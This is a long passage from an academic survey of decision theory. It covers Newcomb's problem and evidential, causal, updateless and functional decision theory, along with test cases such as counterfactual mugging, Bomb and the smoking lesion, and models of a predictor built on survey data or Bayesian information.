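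The result also depends on what the simulation reveals. If Ann learns only how likely Bob is to cooperate, and not what he will do, he has no reason to make that probability higher than one half. At one half, she expects 1 from trusting him, but she could get the same by defecting without paying for the simulation. She therefore never simulates him, and cooperation breaks down. Mutual mistrust also remains an equilibrium in both versions, because Ann has no reason to pay for a simulation if Bob would always defect.

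### Whether mainstream theory already includes these ideas

Program equilibrium and simulation games use ordinary Nash equilibrium, so they support the claim that standard game theory can represent predictors. But their players either choose a program before anyone reads it or face a simulator that hasn't yet acted. Ann, for example, simulates Bob before she moves, so Bob can affect her move by being trustworthy. These players are therefore like an agent in Newcomb's problem who commits before the prediction is made, and their games give no new reason to take one box once the contents are settled.

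Dependency equilibria and perfect prediction equilibria do apply to that later choice, but only because they are based on rejecting the assumption behind Nash equilibrium. A similar idea appears in the old theory of *conjectural variations*, where a firm deciding how much to produce assumes that its rival's output will vary with its own. According to Spohn, James Friedman concluded in 1983 that this assumption isn't meaningful when the firms decide simultaneously and only once. Spohn thinks the objection was to an impossible causal influence, which his own account avoids, but he also says that most people responded to that account with "incredulity and rejection". The recent work on the geometry of dependency equilibria doesn't show that this has changed, since a mathematician can study the solutions of Spohn's equations without believing that players should choose by them.

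## The claim that a new decision theory is needed

EDT and CDT disagree even about the fully specified model with temperaments. This disagreement gives defenders of updateless and functional decision theory (UDT and FDT) their best argument against the view that Newcomb's problem only needs a fuller description. It doesn't by itself show that a third theory is needed, since one could pick EDT or CDT. Defenders argue for a third theory using problems where one or both of the older theories seem to go wrong.

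Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, begin by pairing Newcomb's problem with a version of the lesion example, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. They argue that over many rounds of both problems, the agent who does best takes one box and smokes. CDT recommends smoking but two-boxing, and EDT, without the tickle defence, recommends one-boxing but not smoking. The two problems look alike, but a follower of CDT would treat them differently in advance. Before the forecast, she would sign a contract to take one box, but she wouldn't sign one against smoking, because not smoking wouldn't improve her chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that reflects this difference without needing contracts.

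### What each theory varies and holds fixed

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, set out the procedure that became UDT. He treats the agent as a program S, which receives an input X (all its memories and observations) and has to return an output Y. The world is another program, which calls S at certain points, and the agent may be unsure which of several such programs it lives in. For each possible Y, S works out how these programs would run if it returned Y on input X. It then returns the output with the highest value of

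Σ P_Y(E) × U(E),

where E runs over the possible histories of all the candidate worlds, P_Y(E) is the probability of E if the output is Y, and U(E) is the utility of E.

An agent following this procedure never discards worlds that its observations have ruled out. Usually this makes no difference, because the agent's output on an input X has no effect in a world where it never receives X. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, where the agent states the probability that the next ball is red and scores higher the more probability it gave to the actual outcome. After one red ball is drawn and not replaced, its best answer is 4/9, the same as if it had updated on that ball. UDT differs from ordinary updating only when something in a world where the agent does not receive X depends on what it would do on receiving X.

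Later versions choose outputs for all possible inputs together. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call this policy selection in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Their policies are what game theorists call strategies.

FDT treats an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function that other systems may also compute. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 if people use them to add 6288 and 1048, although neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two outputs *subjunctively depend* on the same function. A predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator, so when the agent imagines two-boxing, she should also imagine that the predictor expected it. The colors of two calculators that both happen to be pink have no such link, since choosing a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink. Yudkowsky and Soares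 put the lesion in this second category because it doesn't model anybody's reasoning.

| Theory | What the agent imagines changing | What changes with it | What she maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Her act | Whatever the act is evidence for | Expected utility given what she has observed |
| CDT | Her act | Whatever the act causes | Expected utility given what she has observed |
| FDT | The output of her decision function | Whatever subjunctively depends on that output | Expected utility of the output |
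| UDT | Her whole strategy | Whatever depends on it, causally or logically | Expected utility before any observation |

Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note that their preferred version of FDT also varies whole strategies. Under that version, the two theories imply the same choices in all the problems below.

UDT and FDT differ from EDT as well as from CDT. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a trading program that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether the scandal has happened and can predict the program perfectly. He asks it for $100 million if there is no scandal and it will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will refuse, but not otherwise. His message explains this rule. Once the program has the message, paying means that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying, to lose $100 million rather than $150 million. But a program that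 pays when asked loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases and $150 million in the rest, an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for a program that refuses. UDT and FDT recommend refusing, as does CDT, because paying has no effect on the scandal. Soares and Fallenstein present this as a case where the tickle defence can't correct EDT's recommendation.

### Transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging

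In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drescher, the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. The predictor puts it there only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind if she sees that both boxes are full. Her two decision points form one information set in the original problem but two here, so a strategy has to specify a choice at each. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about what she would do on seeing full boxes.

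| If both boxes are full | If the large box is empty | Chance of a full box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 | $10,010 |

An agent who compares acts finds that taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever she sees. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes here, as they do for an agent who has peeked into the opaque box. Comparing acts therefore leads to the third row of the table, while comparing strategies leads to the first, which is worth $979,010 more ex ante.

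The wording of the predictor's rule matters in this game. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a demon that fills the box if it predicts one-boxing, but he doesn't specify what the agent sees in the situation it predicts. If she would take one box when both are full and both boxes when one is empty, the demon will be right whichever choice it predicts. If she would do the reverse, neither prediction can be correct, which is the contradiction that Slezak wrongly attributed to the original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid both difficulties by making the prediction depend only on what she would do if she saw that both boxes were full.

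They also point out that the game has the same structure as a problem devised by Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will rescue her only if she will pay $1,000 when they reach the city. Once she is there, paying gains her nothing, so EDT and CDT both recommend keeping the money. Many people who would take both transparent boxes still think she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that moral overtones may explain the difference, since by keeping the money she would betray someone who saved her life. If so, the traveller's payoffs include more than money, and her case supports one-boxing less than it seems to.

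Counterfactual mugging has no such overtones. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, provided it predicted she would have paid on heads. She learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed heads.

| Strategy | Heads | Tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
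| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

After heads, the agent compares losing $100 with losing nothing, so EDT and CDT both recommend refusing. UDT recommends paying, because the strategy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the coin toss. The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. If the strategy of paying raises the probability that the predictor expects payment by d, it is the better strategy before the toss whenever d × $10,000 is more than $100, which means d above 0.01.

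This is harder to accept than one-boxing with transparent boxes, where the agent still gets a million. Here she is like a homeowner whose insurer asks for the premium at the end of a year without a fire. The insurer would have covered a fire only if it had expected her to pay after a year without one, but she already knows there was no fire.

The coin also makes "ex ante" easy to define, since everyone agrees that heads had a probability of one half. Suppose the predictor had instead used a remote digit of π, asking for $100 if the digit is odd. Someone who had calculated that the digit is odd would value the strategy of paying at −$100, but someone who hadn't calculated it would value the strategy at $4,950. UDT has to specify how much an agent should pretend not to know, including facts of arithmetic. Dai assigned such matters to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called logical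 uncertainty an open problem.

### Time inconsistency and commitment

Game theorists are familiar with the difference between comparing acts and comparing strategies. A plan can be optimal ex ante without being sequentially rational, that is, optimal at every point where the player has to act. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. For example, a government may do best to announce that it will never pay ransoms, but once kidnappers have taken a hostage, it will want to pay.

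Soares and Fallenstein give an example with the same structure. A researcher obtains a trading program's code and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the program $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million. The table gives the payoffs in millions of dollars, with the researcher's first.

| | Program would pay | Program would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher releases the virus | 100; −100 | −150; −150 |
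| Researcher holds back | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |

"Release, pay" and "hold back, refuse" are both Nash equilibria. The second is not subgame perfect, because if the researcher did release the virus, the program would do better to pay. A program that follows UDT will still refuse. A researcher who can foresee this holds back, so the program keeps its money.

In effect, the program has chosen its strategy first and the researcher has responded. Macé describes problems with perfect predictors this way in a forum comment. The decision-maker is a Stackelberg leader, who moves first in full view, and the predictor is the follower, who responds as well as it can. UDT selects the leader's best strategy, which is also the one an agent would choose if she could commit visibly.

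For the same reason, Kuhn's theorem doesn't justify the act-by-act comparison. The theorem assumes that the probability of a chance move doesn't depend on the player's strategy. But with transparent boxes, the probability of finding a full box is 0.99 or 0.01 depending on what the agent would do if she found one. A tree that treats the forecast as a chance move leaves out this dependence. One can restore it by letting the predictor move after seeing the agent's strategy, or by adding a simulated choice to the information set where she sees a full box.

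In the games above, this removes the new theory's claim to have discovered something, and Soares and Fallenstein themselves trace policy selection to Gauthier's work. But it doesn't make the theory redundant, because the commitment solution applies to a game that opens with the agent committing, and an agent who never had that move still has to decide what to do. Under subgame perfection she must take both transparent boxes, whereas under UDT she should take one.

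Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to something, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had committed. This doesn't follow, because signing a contract changes what the agent will gain by taking both boxes, and acting as if she had signed one does not. They can reply that a good predictor rewards agents who would act this way, contract or no contract. That is a reason to want to be such an agent, but it doesn't by itself show that she has a reason to leave $1,000 behind when she can see the million.

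They also argue from the value of information. A follower of EDT would pay not to see into the large box, and they find it alarming that a rational agent should expect to lose by learning something. But this is common in games. If others know what a player will learn, they may treat her worse because of it, so she may be better off not learning it.

Commitment can't replace the other half of UDT, the logical link between systems that run the same code. Soares and Fallenstein change the blackmail case so that the researcher already has the program's original code, while the program still has time to rewrite itself before he decides about the virus. He will study the old code to predict whether the program makes that change. Under CDT, nothing the program does now affects what he finds, so it has no reason to change. The predictor in DiGiovanni's argument likewise studied the agent before she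 thought of committing herself. Adding policy selection to CDT doesn't help, because the program's strategy still doesn't cause the researcher's forecast. A program that follows UDT treats his analysis of the old code as the same calculation that it is now carrying out, so it resolves to refuse and expects him to foresee this.

### Bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, thinks that no theory should recommend a lower payoff to someone who knows what every option will bring. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs and illustrates it with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that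 she would take Right. It told her in a note that it had predicted Right and so placed the bomb. She is the last person in the universe and will never meet a predictor again.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 for Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, even though the agent knows she will burn. This is because if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would be no bomb.

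This comes from comparing the expected losses of whole strategies. Let L be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. An agent who would take Left even on seeing the bomb has an expected loss of L × 10⁻²⁴, because she finds a bomb only if the predictor errs. An agent who would take Right on seeing the bomb almost always finds one and pays $100. Left is the better strategy unless L is more than $10²⁶. If the agent values her life at $10 million, her expected loss from taking Left is $10⁻¹⁷.

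But this assumes that the predictor simulated her response to seeing a bomb, which MacAskill's description doesn't specify. A commenter on his post considers a version in which the simulated agent sees no bomb. That agent will take Left, so a bomb in the real box means that the predictor has made a rare mistake. The real agent's best strategy is then to take Left if it is clear and Right if it isn't, and her expected loss is only $100 × 10⁻²⁴. UDT agrees with MacAskill about that version. The original case is therefore under-specified in the strict sense for a follower of UDT, though CDT and EDT recommend Right either way. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) specifies that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

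Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, defends taking Left even in the fuller version. In a comment on MacAskill's post, he argues that a decision problem should always come with a well-defined way of putting agents into it. For Bomb, that process includes the predictor's error rate, and an agent whose strategy is to take Left does better in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. On this view, doing worse in the remaining case doesn't make her strategy a mistake, since a good bet can still lose.

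The comparison works for a bet that somebody has already placed. A gambler can't take her stake back after seeing the result, but the agent in Bomb can still take Right. If she does, nothing bad happens to anyone, since the other cases in which her strategy would have saved $100 aren't real. Demski's argument shows that the strategy is good to have, but MacAskill can accept that and still ask why she should carry it out.

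Bomb is the same kind of counterexample as the earlier ones, because one-boxing with transparent boxes and paying in counterfactual mugging also violate Guaranteed Payoffs. But the loss in Bomb is much larger, which makes the harm of sticking to a strategy hard to ignore. Suppose instead that the trap in Left would cost the agent $200 and the predictor errs once in a hundred times. Always taking Left has an expected cost of $2, compared with $99 for taking Right on seeing the trap. Someone who finds Left less absurd here may be responding to the stakes in Bomb. The principle is the same, though, and MacAskill would still advise the agent who sees the trap to lose $100 rather than $200.

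### What it means to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares give most weight to the argument from utility, which is that followers of FDT get more of what they want. They say that followers of any theory should be glad if a beloved daughter adopted it, and that it would be strange if the correct theory left her worse off.

Schwarz replies that which theory does better depends on how one measures success. Someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once does far better by paying, as CDT recommends. But blackmailers who can recognise followers of FDT will seldom approach them. Yudkowsky and Soares count this advantage, and Schwarz agrees that it matters to an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime. He prefers to judge a decision theory by comparing results across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent got into them. He admits that he can't prove that his test is better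 or that paying the dollar is right, though the latter seems obvious to him.

MacAskill adds that the best theory for the daughter depends on her surroundings. In a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed some other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, because the agent is rewarded or punished for its decision procedure and not for the choices it produces. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it. But a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem fails this test, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. Whether Newcomb's problem counts as fair therefore depends on which kind of dependence one accepts, which is what the two sides already disagree about.

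Demski offers a more precise standard, which judges a strategy by its value under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. MacAskill objects that this standard would have an agent choose an avocado sandwich because she used to expect to prefer avocado, even after she has tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Demski answers that a strategy can depend on what the agent learns. "Hummus if I turn out to prefer it" has a higher prior value than "avocado whatever happens", so UDT recommends it. Demski's standard is clear and ranks UDT first in single-player games, but only because UDT is defined as maximising that value, so it can't show a causal decision theorist that she was using the wrong standard.

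Schwarz's most awkward example for FDT concerns a man deciding whether to have children. Having them would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Schwarz concludes that in this situation people who follow FDT have much worse lives than people who follow CDT. A commenter on his post replied that FDT at least makes its followers more likely to exist. Schwarz compares only people who are already alive, while the commenter also counts those who might never have been born.

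MacAskill himself proposes applying CDT to everything separately. An act or a disposition is right if it has the best expected effects. Defecting may then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though a disposition to cooperate is the right one, because other people respond to the disposition. This captures much of what attracts people to FDT without needing a new account of what depends on what. It also means that an agent may be right to have a disposition but wrong every time she acts on it.

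Schwarz suggests another way to get the same behaviour. A follower of CDT who is too proud to give in to blackmailers will refuse to pay because that is what she most wants. He says that someone designing agents for a world like ours could give them such concerns and keep the theory. These agents would still take both boxes from a predictor, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

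### Impossible suppositions and identical algorithms

A follower of FDT compares two outputs of her decision function by supposing that it returns each of them in turn. But a mathematical function can return only one output for a given input, so at least one of these suppositions is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They think the difficulty is technical, because mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

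Schwarz doubts that this helps. Mathematicians use an impossible supposition to derive a contradiction, and from a contradiction anything follows. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, someone who supposes that it recommends two-boxing could prove both that the box is empty and that it is full. An agent who supposes the impossible while remaining certain of arithmetic also no longer has coherent probabilities. It is also unclear what else the supposition should change, such as whether FDT would have given different answers to other problems.

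He proposes supposing instead that the agent is someone who chooses a certain option in this problem. Such people are possible, so no contradiction arises. This supposition is enough for the games with transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging, since every row in their tables describes a possible agent. Demski likewise recommends judging these theories first by one-player games, where UDT needs no logical counterfactuals. The impossible suppositions become hard to avoid when the agent knows her own code and somebody else is running it, as with the researcher who has the program's original code.

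MacAskill also objects that no fact determines whether two systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the negative of each sum if the sign means what it means to us, but the same sums as ours if people there write positive numbers with a minus sign. The device is physically the same in both cases. Whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm would likewise depend on how someone interprets its symbols, and so would FDT's advice.

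A predictor may not run anything like the agent's algorithm. In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. FDT would then presumably recommend two-boxing, even though recommending one-boxing was supposed to be its great advantage. He also imagines a series of cases in which a simple physical process gradually turns into a full predictor. At some point in the series, FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

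### Pragmatic FDT

A reformulation called pragmatic FDT appeared in July 2026. It responds to MacAskill and Schwarz, and to a new attack by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, who reports that even philosophers sympathetic to the rationalist community, where FDT has most of its supporters, think that it often makes mistakes about decision theory. Pragmatic FDT makes no use of impossible suppositions and doesn't define when two algorithms are the same. The agent looks for a relabelling under which her decision process matches some process in the world. If f is her own function from inputs to outputs and g is the other one, they match when

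g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for the relevant inputs x, where φ translates her inputs and outputs into those of the other process. MacAskill's calculators match, because φ only has to add or remove a minus sign. It doesn't matter which of them "really" adds.

The agent proceeds in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much utility she expects from it.
2. She searches for relabellings that are probably correct.
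3. For each one, she finds the function f with the highest expected utility, assuming that the matching process changes along with her own. She allows for the chance that the relabelling is wrong and the world ignores her choice.
4. If the best result beats the one from CDT, she adopts that function. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

She tests a relabelling by ordinary means. Two copies of a program on different machines are an easy case. With an unfamiliar system, she can feed both processes a wide range of inputs and try to make them diverge. If a predictor is said to have a good record, she can ask for randomised trials to check that it isn't relying on a superficial correlation. The processes need only match in the behaviour that matters to her, just as two thermostats can turn on the heating under the same conditions without sharing any circuitry.

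This answers the calculator objection well. MacAskill also worried that the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under some mapping, so that an agent using FDT would have to imagine the economy changing with her decision. Pragmatic FDT requires a match that she can find, test and benefit from, and nobody has proposed one between a brain and the economy. The theory keeps the sudden switch from taking two boxes to taking one, which happens at the point where a usable match appears. A drawback is that two agents in the same situation may rightly choose differently because one is better at finding matches.

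But the four steps have a gap. Suppose the agent starts out 99.95% sure that the opaque box is full. CDT recommends taking both boxes, for an expected $1,000,500. She then learns with certainty that the predictor simulated her. The best function under that match is one-boxing, which is worth $1,000,000. Under a literal reading of step 4, she goes back to CDT, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The comparison is unfair because the first figure ignores the match she discovered. She should compare one-boxing and two-boxing under the same assumption about the predictor.

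The gap is more serious when the boxes are transparent. An agent who does the CDT calculation after seeing a full box finds that taking both pays $1,001,000, the most any strategy can yield, so she takes both. She gets the result FDT's supporters want only if she calculates as if she hadn't looked. Testable matches can therefore replace algorithmic identity, but they don't determine whether she should judge her choice before or after she sees the boxes.

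Pragmatic FDT addresses that question using game theory. Some predictors only forecast what the agent will actually do, as in Newcomb's original problem. Others respond to what she *would* do in a situation that may never arise, as in counterfactual mugging or the transparent game. A predictor of this second kind is in effect another player. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A proposer who expects the other player to reject a greedy offer won't make one, so how she would respond to an offer she never receives affects the offer she gets.

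Bomb then becomes a case of extortion. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but loses by attacking a company that refuses to pay, so the criminal attacks only companies that seem likely to pay. The predictor's note is the ransom demand, Right means paying, and Left means refusing. A company that never pays is almost never attacked, though once in a trillion trillion times the criminal misjudges it and the company suffers a heavy loss. On this view, taking Left in front of a bomb is the rare bad outcome of a policy that does well in nearly all other cases.

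The translation explains why somebody might want the policy, but it doesn't show that game theory favours carrying it out. The extortion game has the same structure as the game with the virus. "Attack, pay" is its subgame-perfect equilibrium, and "don't attack, refuse" relies on a threat the company would rather not carry out. Under standard theory, a company that hasn't bound itself to refuse should pay the $100 once its data is gone. MacAskill's predictor also can't be deterred, because it is long dead and has nothing to lose. The case for pragmatic FDT concedes most of this at the end, where it grants that critics judge the branch the agent is in, that defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is right.

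## Whether describing the predictor's mechanism settles the answer

Suppose 1,000 agents have played Newcomb's problem. Half took one box and half took both, and the predictor was right about 450 people in each half. Critics who call the problem under-specified want to know how the predictor managed this, and some expect the disagreement to end once they are told. At least four mechanisms could lie behind the record:

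- A questionnaire picks up a fixed trait, as in the model with temperaments.
- A scanner reads how each agent reasons about decisions, and misreads one agent in ten.
- A computer simulates each agent perfectly, but a careless assistant fills one box in ten the wrong way.
- The choice influences the forecast backwards in time, through a signal that goes wrong one time in ten.

| Mechanism | CDT | EDT | FDT |
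|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trait | Both boxes | One box, unless she knows her trait | Both boxes |
| Reading of her reasoning | Both boxes | One box, unless she knows what the scanner found | One box |
| Simulation | One box if she may be the simulation and cares about the real agent, otherwise both | One box | One box |
| Influence backwards in time | One box | One box | One box |

Describing the mechanism ends the disagreement in the last row, which Nozick excluded, and can end it in the third, but not in the first two. CDT's answer depends only on whether the choice can affect the contents of the box. FDT's depends on whether the forecast models the agent's reasoning, and EDT's on whether she already knows something that makes her choice uninformative. A description detailed enough for one theory may therefore be incomplete for another.

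### A predictor that works from survey data

Neal's August 2026 paper examines the first row in the most detail. In 2018, José Luis Bermúdez challenged philosophers to describe a Newcomb problem fully and explain how a rational agent could come to have the conditional probabilities it requires. Neal answers by describing a predictor that someone could run today, though doing so would be expensive and ethically dubious.

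This predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts about them. In one example, the facts are whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 categories. The facts don't have to cause the choice. Height might help predict it only because shorter people are more often women, and women and men might choose differently.

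Suppose there are just two categories, with these invented figures:

| Category | People | Would take one box | Would take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| B | 200 | 110 | 90 |

The obvious rule is to forecast "two" for everyone in A and "one" for everyone in B. This rule correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. These rates add up to far more than the 1.001 that EDT requires for one-boxing, so EDT and CDT already recommend different choices. Neal prefers equal accuracy for both groups, which the predictor can achieve by also forecasting "one" for a random 13.9% of category A. It then correctly predicts 77.0% of each group. This lowers overall accuracy from 87% to 77%, which is worse than the 85% it would get by forecasting "two" for everybody.

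An example with three categories reaches 70.7%, and another with two reaches 94.1%. In the second, a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40% take one box, and nobody outside it does. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for 94.1% of that category and for nobody else. It correctly predicts 94.1% of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers, yet only 40% of its one-boxing forecasts are correct. These proportions are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

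The predictor can't measure them by asking people what they would do, because answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable. Neal suggests deceiving a first group of players. The predictor tells them that it has a certain accuracy, say 70%, backs this up with bribed witnesses, and watches what they choose. If their choices show that 70% is achievable, it can start making real forecasts. Otherwise it tries a lower figure on new people. The search might fail, since the behavior of people told 70% could allow only 65% accuracy, the behavior of people told 65% could allow only 60%, and so on down to chance. Neal thinks this is unlikely but accepts that it is an empirical question.

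Twenty yes-or-no facts would produce over a million categories, too many to survey one by one. A statistical model that considers the facts only in pairs needs 231 parameters instead of about two million. The predictor could use it to sort people into a few groups by their estimated chance of one-boxing, then survey each group to correct the estimates.

A 1992 experiment gives some reason to think that such patterns exist. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas and then a Newcomb problem for small stakes. They claimed that a program had predicted each person's choice from the earlier answers, and 65% took one box. No such program existed, but the psychologists later found a simple rule that used those answers and would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably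 too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

### What the agent may know

Hoefer and Viger describe a game show with a predictor, Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks a student only whether she studies philosophy. She does, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal objects that this isn't Newcomb's problem. The student had just heard her classmates scoff at a contestant who took one box, so she could work out that philosophy students usually take both and that the opaque box was empty. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes too.

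In general, if an agent knows her category and how likely the predictor is to forecast "one" for it, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice. If she doesn't know her category, her choice is evidence about it, and the predictor's accuracy applies to her exactly, even if she knows all the other figures. Almost everyone knows their own height, but most people don't know their brain volume or which gene variants they carry.

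She may also know her category but not how its members usually choose. Her own choice is then evidence about how they choose, and so about the forecast. Neal calculates how confident she should be that the forecast is right when the predictor is 70% accurate and she starts with no idea how common one-boxing is in either of two categories. If the categories are equally large, her probability stays at 70%, whichever choice she makes. If one category contains 80% of the population and the other 20%, the probability is 71.7% for someone in the larger category and 63.1% for someone in the smaller.

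Firmer opinions about other people can distort the figures much more. In Neal's most extreme example, the agent thinks the forecast is right with probability 76.9% if she takes one box but only 28.7% if she takes both. This violates his condition that her knowledge shouldn't affect the predictor's accuracy. But the two figures add up to 105.6%, which is high enough for EDT to recommend one box, as it does in every other case he tabulates. EDT and CDT can therefore disagree even when his condition isn't met.

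Private knowledge is harder to control. An agent who thinks of a clever new argument for two-boxing may doubt that a predictor with survey data could have foreseen it. In one calculation, people who know they belong to an unusual fifth of the population give the forecast a 56.2% chance of being right, compared with about 73.5% for everyone else. The predictor can reduce the problem by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that "unusual" people are common in some of them. Neal doesn't claim that this would always work, since he needs only a case that is easy to imagine and contains nothing fantastic.

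### The predictor's extra data

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, derives a general formula for how an agent's answer depends on what she thinks the predictor knows. He divides the agent into a part that forms beliefs and a part that makes decisions, so that the first can be unsure what the second will do. The predictor shares her prior beliefs and has all her data, possibly more. It calculates a probability that she will take one box and fills the opaque box with that probability.

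Let p be the agent's own probability that she will take one box, and let σ² be the variance of the predictor's figure as she sees it, a measure of how far she expects it to differ from hers. Then

P(full | one box) = p + σ² / p

P(full | both boxes) = p − σ² / (1 − p).

Taking one box makes it more likely that the predictor had found a high probability of one-boxing, and therefore that the box is full. With the usual prizes, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation if

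σ² / (p × (1 − p)) > 0.001.

The left-hand side equals a + b − 1, where a and b are again the accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers. Hoang's theorem therefore gives the familiar threshold for EDT, calculated from the agent's beliefs instead of the predictor's record.

If the predictor has only her data, σ² is zero and she prefers both boxes. If it knows almost exactly what she will do, the left-hand side is close to 1 and she prefers one box. Very little extra knowledge is enough to make her prefer one box. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to choose either way, and expects the predictor's figure to be 48% or 52%. The left-hand side is then 0.0016, so she should take one box.

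Hoang calls these comparisons counterfactual, but he uses only conditional probabilities and deliberately avoids Pearl's operator for interventions, which he doesn't regard as purely Bayesian. A causal decision theorist can accept every line of the proof and treat it as a result about EDT. The theorem also doesn't cover Neal's predictor directly, since an agent with a headache or a clever argument knows things that the predictor doesn't. Hoang expects the same pattern when the agent and the predictor each have data that the other lacks, but he doesn't prove it.

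### The impersonal Newcomb problem

Neal tries to persuade one-boxers with a simpler game in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and leaves them all empty if most would take both. The players learn that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. They should come from a population whose habits they know little about, such as Canadians who have bought a can of tomato soup in the last week.

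| Population | One-boxers get | Two-boxers get |
|---|---|---|
| 80% would take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 80% would take both | $0 | $1,000 |

A player who thinks both populations are equally likely, and that she is typical, will treat her choice as a sample of one. Her probability that the opaque box is full will be 0.8 if she takes one box and 0.2 if she takes both. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, the same as with a predictor that is 80% accurate about individuals. CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

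One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Neal points out that this objection fails here, because everyone in the population finds the same amount in the opaque box and two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers don't, but only because each person takes her own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

A one-boxer can reopen the question by comparing players across many populations. Suppose a country's towns are all the same size, and half are of each kind. Most one-boxers then live in towns where the boxes are full, so across the country one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. But within any town, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. EDT uses the national averages, while CDT uses the local comparison. The impersonal game makes the local comparison easy to see, and that comparison seems the relevant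 one for somebody who can't change where she lives. But a follower of EDT already knows that one-boxing doesn't cause the box to be full, so this need not be new to her.

### From the lesion to the boxes

Neal argues for the same conclusion using the lesion example, where nearly everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. To rule out the tickle defence, he changes the story so that everybody craves cigarettes and knows the statistics, and a trial has shown that smoking has no effect on cancer. If smokers still get cancer more often, the lesion must influence how people *decide*. The agent then has no earlier sign of the lesion to notice, so under EDT it seems she should not smoke.

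Ahmed thinks such a case is absurd, because a lesion that promotes smoking would also do so in people who had never heard of the correlation. Neal replies that we can suppose everybody has heard of it. Eells held that a common cause couldn't affect which decision rule rational people use. Neal replies that decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show how often thoughtful people get decision theory wrong. Neal would still smoke, though he admits that this is an intuition and that a follower of EDT might not share it.

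Ahmed also discusses an argument by the philosopher John Pollock, who in 2010 imagined that the predictor relies on a gene with two variants. An agent who took a genetic test would then take both boxes whatever the result. Pollock concluded that she should also take both boxes without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 for it. Ahmed answers that she faces different problems before and after the test, since her choice is a symptom of the gene only while she doesn't know which variant she has.

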